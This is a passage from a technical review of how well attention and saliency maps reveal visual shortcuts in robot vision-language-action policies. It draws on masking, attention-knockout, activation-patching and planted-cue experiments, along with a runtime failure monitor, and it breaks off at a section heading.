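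The researchers tested four VLAs on ten simulated kitchen tasks from LIBERO-Goal. Every policy completed all ten with the original instructions, and these runs served as references. Each policy then received 130 reworded instructions with the same meaning. Success ranged from 48% for OpenVLA to 92% for π0.5. They recorded each episode until it succeeded or reached 20 seconds, and worked out afterwards when the monitor would have stopped it.

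| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Median time of a correct stop | Failures caught by named-object share alone | Failures caught by action trace alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s | 51% | 72% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s | 53% | 80% |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s | 40% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s | 82% | 100% |

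All the methods had false-stop rates of 3–5%. The named-object share, which is similar to the attention mass defined earlier, caught only 40–82% of failures on its own. Aligning that channel with a successful run raised the range to 60–100%, so when the policy attends to an object matters as well as how much. Adding the other three channels raised the range to 87–100%.

The action trace uses the same alignment but no attention, and it caught 72–100% of failures. Converted to counts, that is about 96 of the 118 failures, compared with 106 for OGAM. Almost all of OGAM's advantage came from OpenVLA, where it caught ten more failures. The action trace did slightly better on UniVLA, and the two were equal on π0.5. Much of what the monitor detects is probably visible in the robot's movements.

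In most of the 12 undetected failures, the policy attended to the right object but the robot physically missed it. In some false stops, attention moved from the gripper to the target a second earlier than in the reference, but the robot went on to succeed.

Darwish and colleagues also generated 87 instructions that combined familiar actions and objects in new ways, 24 of them feasible. None of the four policies carried out any of them, and OpenVLA performed or attempted a task from its training in 43 cases. There were no successful runs to use as references, so the researchers examined OpenVLA's early attention alone. The median share of that attention on the relevant named object was 0.26 in the 23 episodes in which the robot engaged with the object and 0.06 in the others. The share distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.79.

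These results provide little evidence about visual shortcuts, because all the evaluated failures came from changes in wording, while the objects, their positions and the background stayed the same. OGAM also measures departures from a successful run without checking whether that run succeeded for the right reason. If the policy relied on the tablecloth in that run, OGAM would classify equal attention to the tablecloth in a new episode as normal. OGAM might detect a new tablecloth that draws attention away from the objects, but the experiments did not include one.

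### Errors in the masks

All these scores change when the mask is wrong, even if the policy and its map stay the same. In one version of the 256-patch example, 13 of the 26 highest-scoring patches lie on the robot or target. The segmentation network might miss six task patches that together hold 10% of the attention and include five of the top 26. It might instead add ten background patches to the mask, with average attention and none in the top 26.

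| Score | Correct mask | Six task patches missing | Ten background patches added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass on the task region | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Task attention relative to background, per patch | 5.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| IoU₉₀ | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Nuisance share of the top 26 patches | 50% | 69% | 50% |

A mask that is too large makes the mass look better but lowers the IoU and the per-patch ratio. A mask that misses part of the target makes every score in the table look worse, so a policy that attends closely to the cup can appear to rely on the background. Peak hit either stays the same or switches between 0 and 1, depending on whether the error covers the strongest patch. *Embodied Interpretability* states that segmentation errors directly affect NMR on real robots.

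OGAM was less sensitive to such errors, at least in simulation. Darwish and colleagues replaced the simulator's object masks with masks from two vision models, using Grounding DINO to find the objects and SAM 2 to track them. At a resolution of 256 × 256, these models treated the cabinet and its three drawers as one object. After recalibration, the monitor caught 82–100% of failures, compared with 87–100% using the simulator's masks, and false stops remained at 3–5%. Some masking errors may cancel out because they also affect the successful episodes used for calibration.

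The gripper's mask in that test still came from the simulator, on the assumption that a real robot could calculate it from its joint positions. When SAM 2 tracked the gripper as well, the gripper's mask spread into the arm. Detection then fell to 76% for OpenVLA and 84% for UniVLA, but was 93% for OpenVLA-OFT and 100% for π0.5.

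## Do the regions a map highlights actually drive the robot's actions?

A map's score is informative about a policy only if the map is faithful, meaning that its high-scoring regions are the ones where alterations change the policy's behaviour. An unfaithful map can raise a false alarm by highlighting a region that has no effect, or hide a shortcut by missing a region that has one. A map's sensible appearance is not evidence that it is faithful. People expect a policy to use the cup, so a map centred on the cup will convince them even if the policy follows the tablecloth.

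### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights do not reliably show why a model made a prediction. They studied small recurrent networks for language tasks, most with a single attention layer. The attention weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing each word. Keeping the trained network and the text fixed, they then searched for different attention weights that gave almost the same prediction, and often found them. For one negative film review, the two sets of weights highlighted different words. They argued that if contradictory maps can accompany the same prediction, neither map can be treated as the reason for it.

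Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. A trained network computes its attention from the input, so it might never produce the weights that someone inserts by hand. They therefore trained complete networks to match the original predictions with different attention, which was harder than changing the weights by hand. When they gave both sets of weights to a simpler network as a fixed guide, the original weights helped more. On some datasets, forcing the attention to be uniform hardly reduced accuracy, so those datasets couldn't be used to test whether attention explains predictions. They also pointed out that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

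The reply shows that trained attention can contain useful information about a task, but researchers still have to test separately for each policy whether hiding a highly attended region of a camera image would change the robot's action.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced a test for attribution methods. Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the map after each step. A map that reflects what the network learned should change. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map after the upper layers had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compared such methods to edge detectors, which also draw convincing outlines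 of objects without using the network.

Some attention maps for robot policies would fail a version of this test because of how they are computed. *Embodied Interpretability*, for example, used the vision encoder's attention as a baseline. Randomising every layer after the encoder would make the robot's actions useless but leave that attention unchanged.

Alexander Binder and colleagues questioned the randomization test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023). Even when the upper layers are random, strong activations in the untouched lower layers tend to keep a strong influence on the output, so a faithful map may change only partly. Uninformative, noisy maps can also score well because they change a lot. The test therefore can't show that a map is faithful or rank methods by how much their maps change, though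 it can expose a map that ignores the learned weights.

### Attention and masking on the same policies

Shi and colleagues applied both attention maps and interventions to π0.5 and OpenVLA, so the two methods can be compared directly. They measured attention on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, over each half of the rollout and over the full rollout. The robot and the task's objects received 0.54 to 0.59 of OpenVLA's attention and 0.58 to 0.63 of π0.5's. The strongest patch fell on the robot or an object 92–96% of the time for OpenVLA but only 62–63% for π0.5. π0.5 therefore appears to rely much more on the background when judged by its strongest patches.

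The researchers then hid parts of the camera images throughout each rollout and measured success on four groups of LIBERO tasks. Without masking, average success was 86.6% for π0.5, 69.5% for OpenVLA and 96.2% for OpenVLA-OFT. The table lists the average drop in success in percentage points.

| Hidden region | Fill | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Background colour | 76 | 48 | 60 |
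| Target | Mosaic | 29 | 14 | 18 |
| Gripper | Background colour | 53 | 52 | 3 |
| Gripper | Black | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Whole robot | Background colour | 56 | 69 | 18 |
| Robot without gripper | Background colour | 7 | 47 | 5 |
| Background | Black | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| Background | Mosaic | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The maps correctly indicated that the robot and the objects matter, but the peaks were misleading for π0.5. Its strongest attention often lay on the background, yet it depended completely on the target. On LIBERO-10, where the attention was measured, hiding the target with background colour reduced π0.5's success from 75% to zero and OpenVLA's from 54% to 5%.

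The attention scores also didn't show which of the two models depends more on the target. The overlap between high attention and the target alone (IoU₉₀) was 0.13–0.15 for OpenVLA and 0.13–0.14 for π0.5. But averaged over all four task groups, π0.5 lost 76 points when the target was hidden, while OpenVLA lost 48. OpenVLA lost more, 69 points, when the whole robot was hidden. A score that combines robot and object in one mask cannot separate reliance on the robot from reliance on the object.

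OpenVLA probably depends on seeing the robot because the correct movement depends on where the gripper is. It receives only an image and a prompt, so hiding the arm removes its only direct evidence of the arm's position. OpenVLA-OFT also receives the gripper's position and orientation as a separate input, and its performance drops much less when the arm is hidden. Shi and colleagues regard OpenVLA's dependence as a sign of shortcuts, but while it makes the model fragile, it isn't a visual shortcut as defined here.

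Hiding the background lowered average success for all three models, but the size of the drop depended on the fill. Blacking it out reduced success by 25–30 points, perhaps partly because such scenes never occurred in training. A mosaic reduced it by only 3–8 points, but a mosaic preserves rough colours and layout, which a policy could still use. The fill also mattered for the gripper. Painting it the background colour reduced π0.5's success by 53 points, while painting it black reduced it by only 7, presumably because a black silhouette still shows where the gripper is.

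Replacing the target with background colour only slightly affected X-VLA, a fourth model, on the LIBERO-Object tasks, where its success rate fell from 98.6% to 94.2%. The model must have located the object in some other way, perhaps from its usual position or from traces left by the mask. On LIBERO-10, the same change reduced its success rate from 96.0% to 46.4%.

### Controlling for the size of the mask

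A large mask can disrupt a policy more than a small one simply because it changes more of the input. The background usually covers far more of the image than the target, so the effects of masking each are hard to compare. Lee and colleagues address this problem with two controls of equal size in their tests of 3D coordinate maps.

Hiding the coordinates of the target and the robot while leaving the colour image untouched lowered success on eight pick-and-place tasks by about 11 percentage points. Moving a mask of the same shape to a random, irrelevant part of the scene lowered it by only 1.4 points, and hiding the same number of scattered pixels lowered it by 0.4. The scattered pixels control for the amount of missing data, and the shifted mask also controls for the effect of a large connected hole, which is harder to fill in from neighbouring pixels.

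The controls make it unlikely that the loss came from masking itself. They also support the gradient map, which had highlighted the target's coordinates. But because the mask covered robot and target together, the test can't separate their contributions. The intact colour image could still have guided the robot, which may explain why it succeeded in 42.1% of trials without the coordinates. For the same reason, the small loss from the shifted mask does not rule out that the robot relied on the background's colours.

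### Image information that reaches the action through text

An attention map from action tokens to image patches shows only information that travels directly from image to action. In a VLA, information can also travel from the image to a word in the prompt, and from there to an action token. Suppose an action token gives 10% of its attention to the cup's patch and 60% to the word "cup", and that word gave half of its own attention to the cup's patch in an earlier layer. The indirect route then has a weight of 30%, three times that of the direct route, but the map would show only the direct 10%.

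Shi and colleagues tested these routes with attention knockout, which adds a term M to the attention scores:

a_ij ∝ exp(q_i · k_j / √d + M_ij)

Setting M_ij to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so token i can no longer attend to token j. All other connections remain available. The table shows success rates over 200 episodes per task group, with the connections blocked in every layer.

| Policy | Blocked connection | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
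|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5 | Action reading image | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Action reading text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5 | Image and text reading each other | 0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| π0.5 | Image and text reading each other, and action reading text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
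| OpenVLA | Action reading image | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
| OpenVLA | Action reading text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unmodified π0.5 succeeded on 93.5% of LIBERO-10 episodes here but 75% in the masking experiment, so the drops in success rate in the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

For π0.5, the direct connection from image to action is essential. OpenVLA still succeeded in 44% of the Spatial episodes without it, more than half its usual rate. Its prompt comes after the image patches, so the prompt tokens can carry information from the image to the action. When the researchers also removed the image while the network was processing the prompt, success fell to zero, which suggests that OpenVLA had not simply been replaying memorised movements. With only the indirect route through the prompt, success on the long tasks of LIBERO-10 was just 1%.

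In π0.5, information also travels in the opposite direction, from text to image tokens. All the Goal tasks share one scene, so the policy needs the instruction to tell them apart. The policy succeeded 96.5% of the time even when the action tokens couldn't attend to any text, but only 11.5% of the time when image and text tokens couldn't attend to each other. The image tokens must therefore have carried information about the instruction.

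Knockouts can also mislead, because blocking a connection can put the network in a state it never encountered in training. On LIBERO-10, preventing image and text tokens from attending to each other reduced π0.5's success to zero. Also blocking the action tokens from attending to the text raised it to 71.5%. Since removing more information helped, missing information can't explain the original failure. The action tokens were probably attending to text tokens that had become abnormal without the image. The combined knockout also cuts π0.5 off from the instruction, so its 71.5% success is further evidence that a policy can identify the task from the scene.

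### Why a patch is more than its own pixels

Image information also moves between patches, because each layer adds information from other tokens to each token. If one patch shows bare table and another shows a cup, the table patch's token can contain some information about the cup after a single layer, and later layers can spread it to more tokens. An action token that attends to the table patch may therefore be receiving the cup's position.

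A bright spot on an empty tabletop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the policy relies on the background, as Cui and colleagues' study of background patches already suggested. The same process can also hide a shortcut. The cup's token may have taken in the colour of the surrounding tablecloth, so an action token could get that colour from the cup's patch. The map would then be centred on the cup even if the cloth determined the action.

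Pixel masking measures where in the scene the network's information came from, because replacing the cup's pixels before the image enters the network removes information that would otherwise have spread to other tokens. An attention map shows which tokens the network uses later, after the information may have moved. The two can therefore disagree even when both are computed correctly.

### Swapping internal representations

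*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) used activation patching to trace this movement in π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. The method runs a policy on two inputs, copies selected internal values from one run into the other, and measures how the robot's planned path changes. For example, the first run's instruction might be to pick up an apple that lies to the left of a banana.

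The size of the effect is

E = ⟨τ_patched − τ_original, τ_other − τ_original⟩ / ‖τ_other − τ_original‖²

where each τ is a planned path of the gripper and τ_other is the path to the other object in the original scene. E is 0 if the swap doesn't move the path towards the other object and 1 if it moves it all the way there.

The two runs differed in the instruction, in the positions of the objects, or in both. When both differ, the changes cancel out, because the instruction in the second run is for the banana instead of the apple, but the banana is now on the left, where the apple was. Each kind of information should therefore produce a different pattern.

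| Information in the copied values | Only instruction differs | Only positions differ | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the objects | Path stays | Path changes | Path changes |
| Which object to pick up | Path changes | Path stays | Path changes |
| Location to reach for | Path changes | Path changes | Path stays |

In early layers, the image tokens encoded the positions of the objects, and the noun in the instruction encoded which object to pick up. In later layers, text tokens encoded the location to reach for. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, swapping four text tokens produced 89% of the effect of swapping all the text. These were the target noun, the full stop after the instruction and two occurrences of "the". All four help determine where the robot reaches, but an image map would not show them.

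The experiment also confirmed that π0.5's image tokens contain information from the instruction. Swapping them between two runs with identical images but different instructions redirected the robot's path. The same swap had no effect in MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, because their image tokens come before the instruction and cannot attend to it. The same attention map could therefore mean different things in models with different architectures.

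The part of the network that generates actions got most of its information from only a few layers. In π0.5, replacing the information from three adjacent layers moved the robot's path more than 70% of the way to the other object. A policy restricted to layers 14–16 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials on a real robot, compared with 64 for the unrestricted policy. A map that averages all 18 layers gives layers 14–16 only a sixth of the weight.

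MolmoBot provides a stronger test of whether the choice of layers matters. After the same additional training, a version that used only layer 24 had an average success rate of 44.5%, compared with 17.8% for a version that used only layer 12. The less influential layers still contribute something, because replacing the information from all of them had a noticeable effect.

The patching experiments covered only the first moment of each episode and 13 pairs of objects. They also swapped all the image tokens from a camera together. They can show that information about where to reach moves into text tokens, but not whether the policy inferred that location from the target or from a misleading landmark beside it.

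### Similar maps with different sensitivity to the target

Jain and Wallace changed the attention while keeping the prediction almost the same. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did nearly the opposite with π0.5. Changing how its last six layers combine information made the policy more sensitive to the target but left the attention maps almost the same.

Normally, layer k adds an update Δh_k to the hidden state h_(k−1). STAR adds a running average of recent updates instead:

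m_k = β m_(k−1) + (1 − β) Δh_k

h_k = h_(k−1) + m_k

The factor β varies between 0.25 and 0.55 depending on the robot's recent movement. To measure sensitivity, the researchers replaced the target's pixels with the image's average colour and computed the relative change in the hidden state, ‖h_original − h_masked‖ / ‖h_original‖. STAR increased this change at layer 18 from 0.056 to 0.087. The attention maps at layers 13, 16 and 18 looked similar with and without STAR, and the share of attention on the target was also similar. The similarity at layer 13 is weak evidence because that is the first altered layer, and the network computes its attention before the alteration takes effect.

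A gradient map did show the change. Zhao and colleagues averaged the actions in a chunk and computed the gradient of the result along its own direction. The target's share of this gradient increased on all five groups of tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered objects, instructions and scenes. This agrees with the masking result, although opposite movements within a chunk can cancel when the actions are averaged.

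Most of the increase in sensitivity with STAR was a stronger response to masking in general. The researchers also masked scattered pixels and a background rectangle of similar area as controls. Without STAR, masking the target changed the hidden state 1.81 times as much as the stronger control did. With STAR, the ratio was 1.98, an increase of only about 9%. These ratios imply that the response to the control mask also rose, from about 0.031 to 0.044.

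The change in behaviour was also small. Average success on LIBERO-PRO rose from 48.2% to 50.1%, almost entirely because success on tasks with changed goals rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. On tasks with altered backgrounds, lighting or textures, success went from 65.8% to 65.0%, which gives no sign that STAR made the policy less dependent on its surroundings. The experiment shows that attention maps can fail to reveal a modest change in what drives the policy, but it does not show that they would also do so for a large one.

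## Can a map expose an unsuspected shortcut, or show that there is none?

Papers on robot policies sometimes show attention concentrated on the gripper and the target object and conclude that the policy ignores its surroundings. That conclusion assumes that the map is faithful, that any shortcut would be visible on it, and that someone who didn't already suspect the shortcut would recognise it.

### Inferring robustness from attention maps

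In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw this kind of conclusion about a VLA trained with the help of a world model, a network that predicts the results of an action. In simulated scenes from SimplerEnv, the policy's attention maps highlight the gripper, the target and the places where they touch, while wall tiles and countertops receive little attention. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policy has "strong immunity to visual distractor noise".

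The maps can't establish this, because they don't show what the robot does when someone adds or moves a distractor. The display could also make attention look more focused than it is. In similar maps elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues colour only the top 3–10% of the attention mass. If that range is meant literally, at least 90% of the attention is uncoloured, wherever it falls.

The paper's success rates are better evidence than its maps that the policy doesn't depend on a fixed background. On 12 simulated two-armed tasks from RoboTwin, the policy succeeded 85.7% of the time in plain scenes and 86.1% when the simulator randomly varied the clutter, lighting, backgrounds, object arrangements and instruction wording. If it had depended on a fixed background, it should have done worse in the varied scenes. But the same VLA without the world model was just as stable, at 80.1% and 80.2%,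 so WorldGuide's training doesn't explain the stability. If the training scenes varied in the same ways, the result is also weak evidence of how the policy would handle unfamiliar backgrounds.

The training method gives another reason to expect less reliance on incidental cues. The world model learns to distinguish successes from failures in pairs that look nearly alike. When Liu and colleagues instead paired successes and failures at random within each task, the success rate in the plain scenes fell from 85.7% to 78.3%. They attribute the drop to the world model learning differences in scene layout and progress. This is indirect evidence about the policy. Their real-robot trials don't test distractors, since every policy faced the same lighting and object layouts. WorldGuide succeeded in 11 of 60 of those trials, compared with 7 of 60 for each of π0 and π0.5.

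### Shortcuts planted in image classifiers

To test whether maps reveal unsuspected shortcuts, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. They can create such models by planting a shortcut in the training data, in the form of a misleading cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers that estimated a child's developmental stage from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or recognised dog breeds.

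They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class, such as the X-rays of children before puberty. They then checked that the classifier had learned the shortcut by computing

score = P(prediction is class j with the cue | prediction is not class j without it)

where j is the class that came with the cue in training. A score above 0.85 counted as reliance on the cue. For comparison, they also trained clean models, which scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

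Next, they computed maps with four gradient methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the cue, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover the four methods, and all the images contain the cue.

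| Task | Tag, model relies on it | Tag, clean model | Blur, model relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it for clean models, which did not use the tag. For dog breeds, the plain gradient maps of clean models resembled the ideal map slightly more (0.76) than those of models that used the tag (0.71). An analyst who saw such a map could easily and wrongly conclude that a clean model used the tag.

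The blur produced the opposite error, in which the models relied on it but their maps hardly resembled the ideal one. This result is less certain than it appears in the table, because an appendix also lists values of 0.49–0.92 for blur in the hand X-rays, under a measure that the paper doesn't define.

An analyst who doesn't suspect a cue may also have no images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps of tag-reliant and clean models on images without the tag. They found similarities of 0.64–0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32–0.42 for the other methods, and concluded that the maps would not alert the analyst. The lower values mean that the maps differed, but the maps of two clean models might also differ, and an analyst with only one model has nothing to compare its maps with.

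They also asked 200 people to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely don't deploy it) to 5 (definitely deploy it). Some were warned about possible misleading cues. People who saw only the predictions of a model with a shortcut gave it a median rating of 4. SmoothGrad maps lowered the median to 3, with or without the warning, so people became more hesitant but didn't reject the model. The median fell to 2 only for people who had been warned and saw results from TCAV. That method measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user chooses, so someone has to think of testing the tag first.

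### Can a trained classifier find what people miss?

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replied that maps can contain evidence of a shortcut even when people can't see it. It also criticised the similarity measure, which gave pure noise a score of 0.965 and an ideal map a score of 1 in a simple test with artificial maps. A high similarity therefore doesn't by itself show that a map highlights the cue.

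Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that didn't, each from different starting weights. They trained the second classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could identify which kind had produced each map from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance. Because models within each group also differ from one another, the second classifier can't succeed just by detecting that two networks have different maps.

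The images showed simple flat shapes or rendered 3D shapes, and the maps came from integrated gradients. The last two columns cover images without the cue, from a class that had never appeared with it.

| Planted cue | Flat shapes, all images | 3D shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unrelated images | 3D shapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in a corner | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
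| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the shortcut in the maps of unrelated 3D images, but the second classifier was almost always right. It also detected noise spread across the whole image, which has no specific location for a map to highlight.

This doesn't let an analyst find unknown shortcuts. The second classifier learned from models with the same cue it later had to detect, so the cue was unknown only to a human viewer. The classifier may also have detected other effects of training on altered images. For example, training on noisy images could change a network's gradients everywhere, even if the network doesn't rely on the noise for a particular prediction. To use the method on robots, a laboratory would have to train dozens of policies with and without each suspected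 cue.

### Claims about game-playing agents

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined claims that researchers based on saliency maps of agents that play Atari games. It found 46 such claims in 11 papers. In all of them, the researchers treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three of the claims.

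Atrey and colleagues tested claims of this kind by editing the state of the game, which kept the images realistic. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the upper rows. A map from their agent highlighted such a gap, which was consistent with the popular claim that agents learn to aim at gaps. If that claim were right, moving the gap should move the highlight with it. Instead, when they shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker on one side and stronger on the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The general explanation was therefore wrong, although the map may still have been faithful to a policy that responds to this gap in this place.

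In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure, even though an agent doesn't need the score to play well. Atrey and colleagues held the score constant, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These edits reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, which confirms that its play depended on the score. The maps had pointed to an unexpected cue but didn't show how the agent used it. The highlight on the score stayed much the same under all four edits, and its changes correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04–0.27).

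A third claim, that enemies near the player are highlighted more strongly, failed before anything was edited. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also had almost no effect on the highlight, which suggests that people who watch only a few episodes can easily see a pattern that isn't there.

None of these experiments used manipulation policies. The Atari agents learned from rewards rather than demonstrations, and the image classifiers chose a single label rather than a series of movements. Maps may be more useful for robots when the cue appears in almost every image. If a bowl stands beside the cup in every demonstration, an analyst won't have to search for an image that shows it. A highlight on the bowl could then raise a suspicion that someone can test by moving the bowl. Other cues are much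 harder to see on a map.

### Cues on the target itself

A map shows where information comes from, but not which property of that place matters. Suppose a policy must carry tall cups to the right and short ones to the left, and every tall cup in training is green while every short one is purple. Let h be 1 for a tall cup and −1 for a short one, and let g be 1 for green and −1 for purple. The policy moves right when

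w₁h + w₂g

is positive. Both properties come from the same patch of the image, and in training h always equals g. Weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore give the same actions, and a masking test that removes the whole cup gives both policies the same map, centred on the cup. A tall purple cup would separate them, because the first policy would carry it right and the second would carry it left.

In the cup-colour test in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, SmolVLA-V1 sometimes followed the colour instead of the instruction. Attention on the cup would not have revealed this, because even a policy that obeys the instruction has to attend to the cup to grasp it. Attention on the chosen object would also not have revealed that the standard ACT policy in Chavan and colleagues' study chose objects mainly by colour.

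Relying on the target's usual position is another shortcut that a map can't distinguish from proper use of the target. If X-VLA found the painted-over objects in Shi and colleagues' tests from their usual positions, its map could highlight those positions. In a familiar scene, the objects would be there too, so the map would look correct.

### Cues without a location

Lighting, blur and camera position affect the whole image, so no single region contains the cue. For example, π0's reliance on the camera viewpoint in *When Listening Becomes Easier* might not be visible on a map. A new viewpoint changes the bowl's apparent size and angle as well as the background, so a policy could recognise the viewpoint from the bowl alone. Its map would then highlight the bowl, just as the map of a policy without the shortcut would.

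A strong influence such as lighting can disappear from a map when its attribution is spread evenly across the image. If a laboratory recorded one task in the morning and another in the evening, a policy might partly use average brightness to decide which task to do. In an image of 256 patches, brightness might account for 60% of the total attribution, spread across every patch, while the target's five patches account for the other 40%.

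| | Share from brightness | Share from the target | Total per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 5 target patches | 0.23% | 8% | 8.23% |
| Each of the other 251 patches | 0.23% | 0% | 0.23% |

Brightness has more influence overall, but each target patch looks about 35 times as important as any other patch. A display that coloured only the patches that make up the top 10% of the total would show two patches, both on the target. The map would look ideal even though the policy relied mostly on the time of day.

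A complete map with a numerical scale would show that the other patches add up to 59% of the total. But it wouldn't identify brightness as the reason, because many small influences from the table, the wall and the robot would produce the same map. The planted blur raises a similar problem for robots. If a camera went slightly out of focus between two recording sessions, a policy could use the sharpness of the image to tell which task to do.

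### Cues outside the current image

Image maps leave out joint positions, so they can't reveal a shortcut that relies on those positions. If the cup always stands within a centimetre of the same spot, a policy could learn to close the gripper at a particular set of joint positions, whether or not a cup is there. Its image map might still highlight the cup, because the policy uses the cup's pixels to guide the approach.

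The cue can also lie in the past. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a "copycat problem" in policies that receive several successive observations. These policies can learn to work out the demonstrator's previous action and repeat it. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green, in a recording of 200 steps. The actions are

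brake, brake, …, brake, accelerate, accelerate, …, accelerate

A policy that repeats the previous action is correct at every step except the one where the driver starts to accelerate, so its accuracy is 99.5%. But a car that drives this way never moves, because its own previous action is always to brake.

Wen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in six simulated control tasks, mostly walking or running. Each policy received two successive sets of joint positions. The researchers trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. The network's error was 3 to 38 times lower for the imitators than for the experts they had learned from, so the imitators were repeating themselves more than the experts. In one case, a simulated walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent.

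Prediction error did not reveal the problem. On the Hopper task, the plain imitator's error in predicting the expert's next action was about a tenth that of a version trained to discard unneeded information about the previous action. But the plain imitator earned less than half as much reward (293 compared with 683).

These policies had no cameras, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy had not yet significantly improved results with images. Still, the same shortcut is possible in a manipulation policy that takes two successive frames as input. Suppose a demonstrator often pauses above the cup before closing the gripper. If the gripper is in the same place in both frames, the policy can infer that the previous action was to stay still and repeat it, leaving the robot stuck above the cup. This shortcut depends on the gripper's position, so the policy's map would highlight the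 gripper, and a reader would take this as a good sign.

### Moments and scenes that nobody examined

A policy can use the right cue in one phase of a task and the wrong one in another. When extra receptacles had the same shape as the target, Chavan and colleagues' ACT policy almost always picked up the correct object but usually failed to place it correctly. Maps from the picking phase could all show no sign of a shortcut, because the policy didn't yet have to choose a receptacle.

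Papers usually print maps for only a few moments, which makes a brief shortcut easy to miss. If a shortcut affects 5 of the 200 frames in a rollout, ten frames chosen at random will miss all five about 77% of the time. Even if 60 randomly chosen frames from different rollouts all have clean maps, the shortcut could still affect up to 5% of frames, at the usual 95% confidence level. This calculation assumes that the map would reveal the shortcut in any affected frame.

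Maps from successful rollouts in the training scenes can't show how a policy would behave in a new scene. In a familiar scene, the target may give the policy enough evidence that another cue adds little. A new scene could make the target harder to recognise and leave the policy dependent on that other cue. As earlier examples showed, maps can also miss redundant cues, and background information can reach the policy through the target's own patches.

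### Attention to the background can be legitimate

A map can highlight the background even when the policy isn't using a shortcut. A policy that works from several camera positions has to determine where the robot and table are relative to the camera. The table's edge or the robot's base can show this, so a policy that handles new viewpoints well might attend to them more than one that has memorised a single view.

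The same landmark can be legitimate or misleading, depending on what the policy infers from it. The table's edge is a legitimate guide to the table's height. But if the cup always stood 30 cm from the edge in training, the policy could also use the edge to guess the cup's position, which is a shortcut. A map would highlight the edge in both cases. Changing the cup's distance from the edge would show whether the policy relies on the shortcut.

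A task can also require the policy to attend to more than the target object. To pick up the cup that is left of the bowl, the policy has to find the bowl. To pick up the larger of two cups, it has to compare them. Even an irrelevant object may draw attention while the policy rules it out as the target. For example, a policy that looks at a purple cube and then correctly picks up the red one may have used the purple cube only to rule it out.

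The planted tags in X-rays and dog photographs suggest that false alarms can also arise when a map highlights a conspicuous object that hardly affects the model's decision. In robot policies, background patches may also receive high attention because they store information about the whole scene, as Cui and colleagues found. A highlight on the background is therefore a reason to test the robot with that part of the scene changed, not evidence of a shortcut by itself.

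### What a clean map would need to prove

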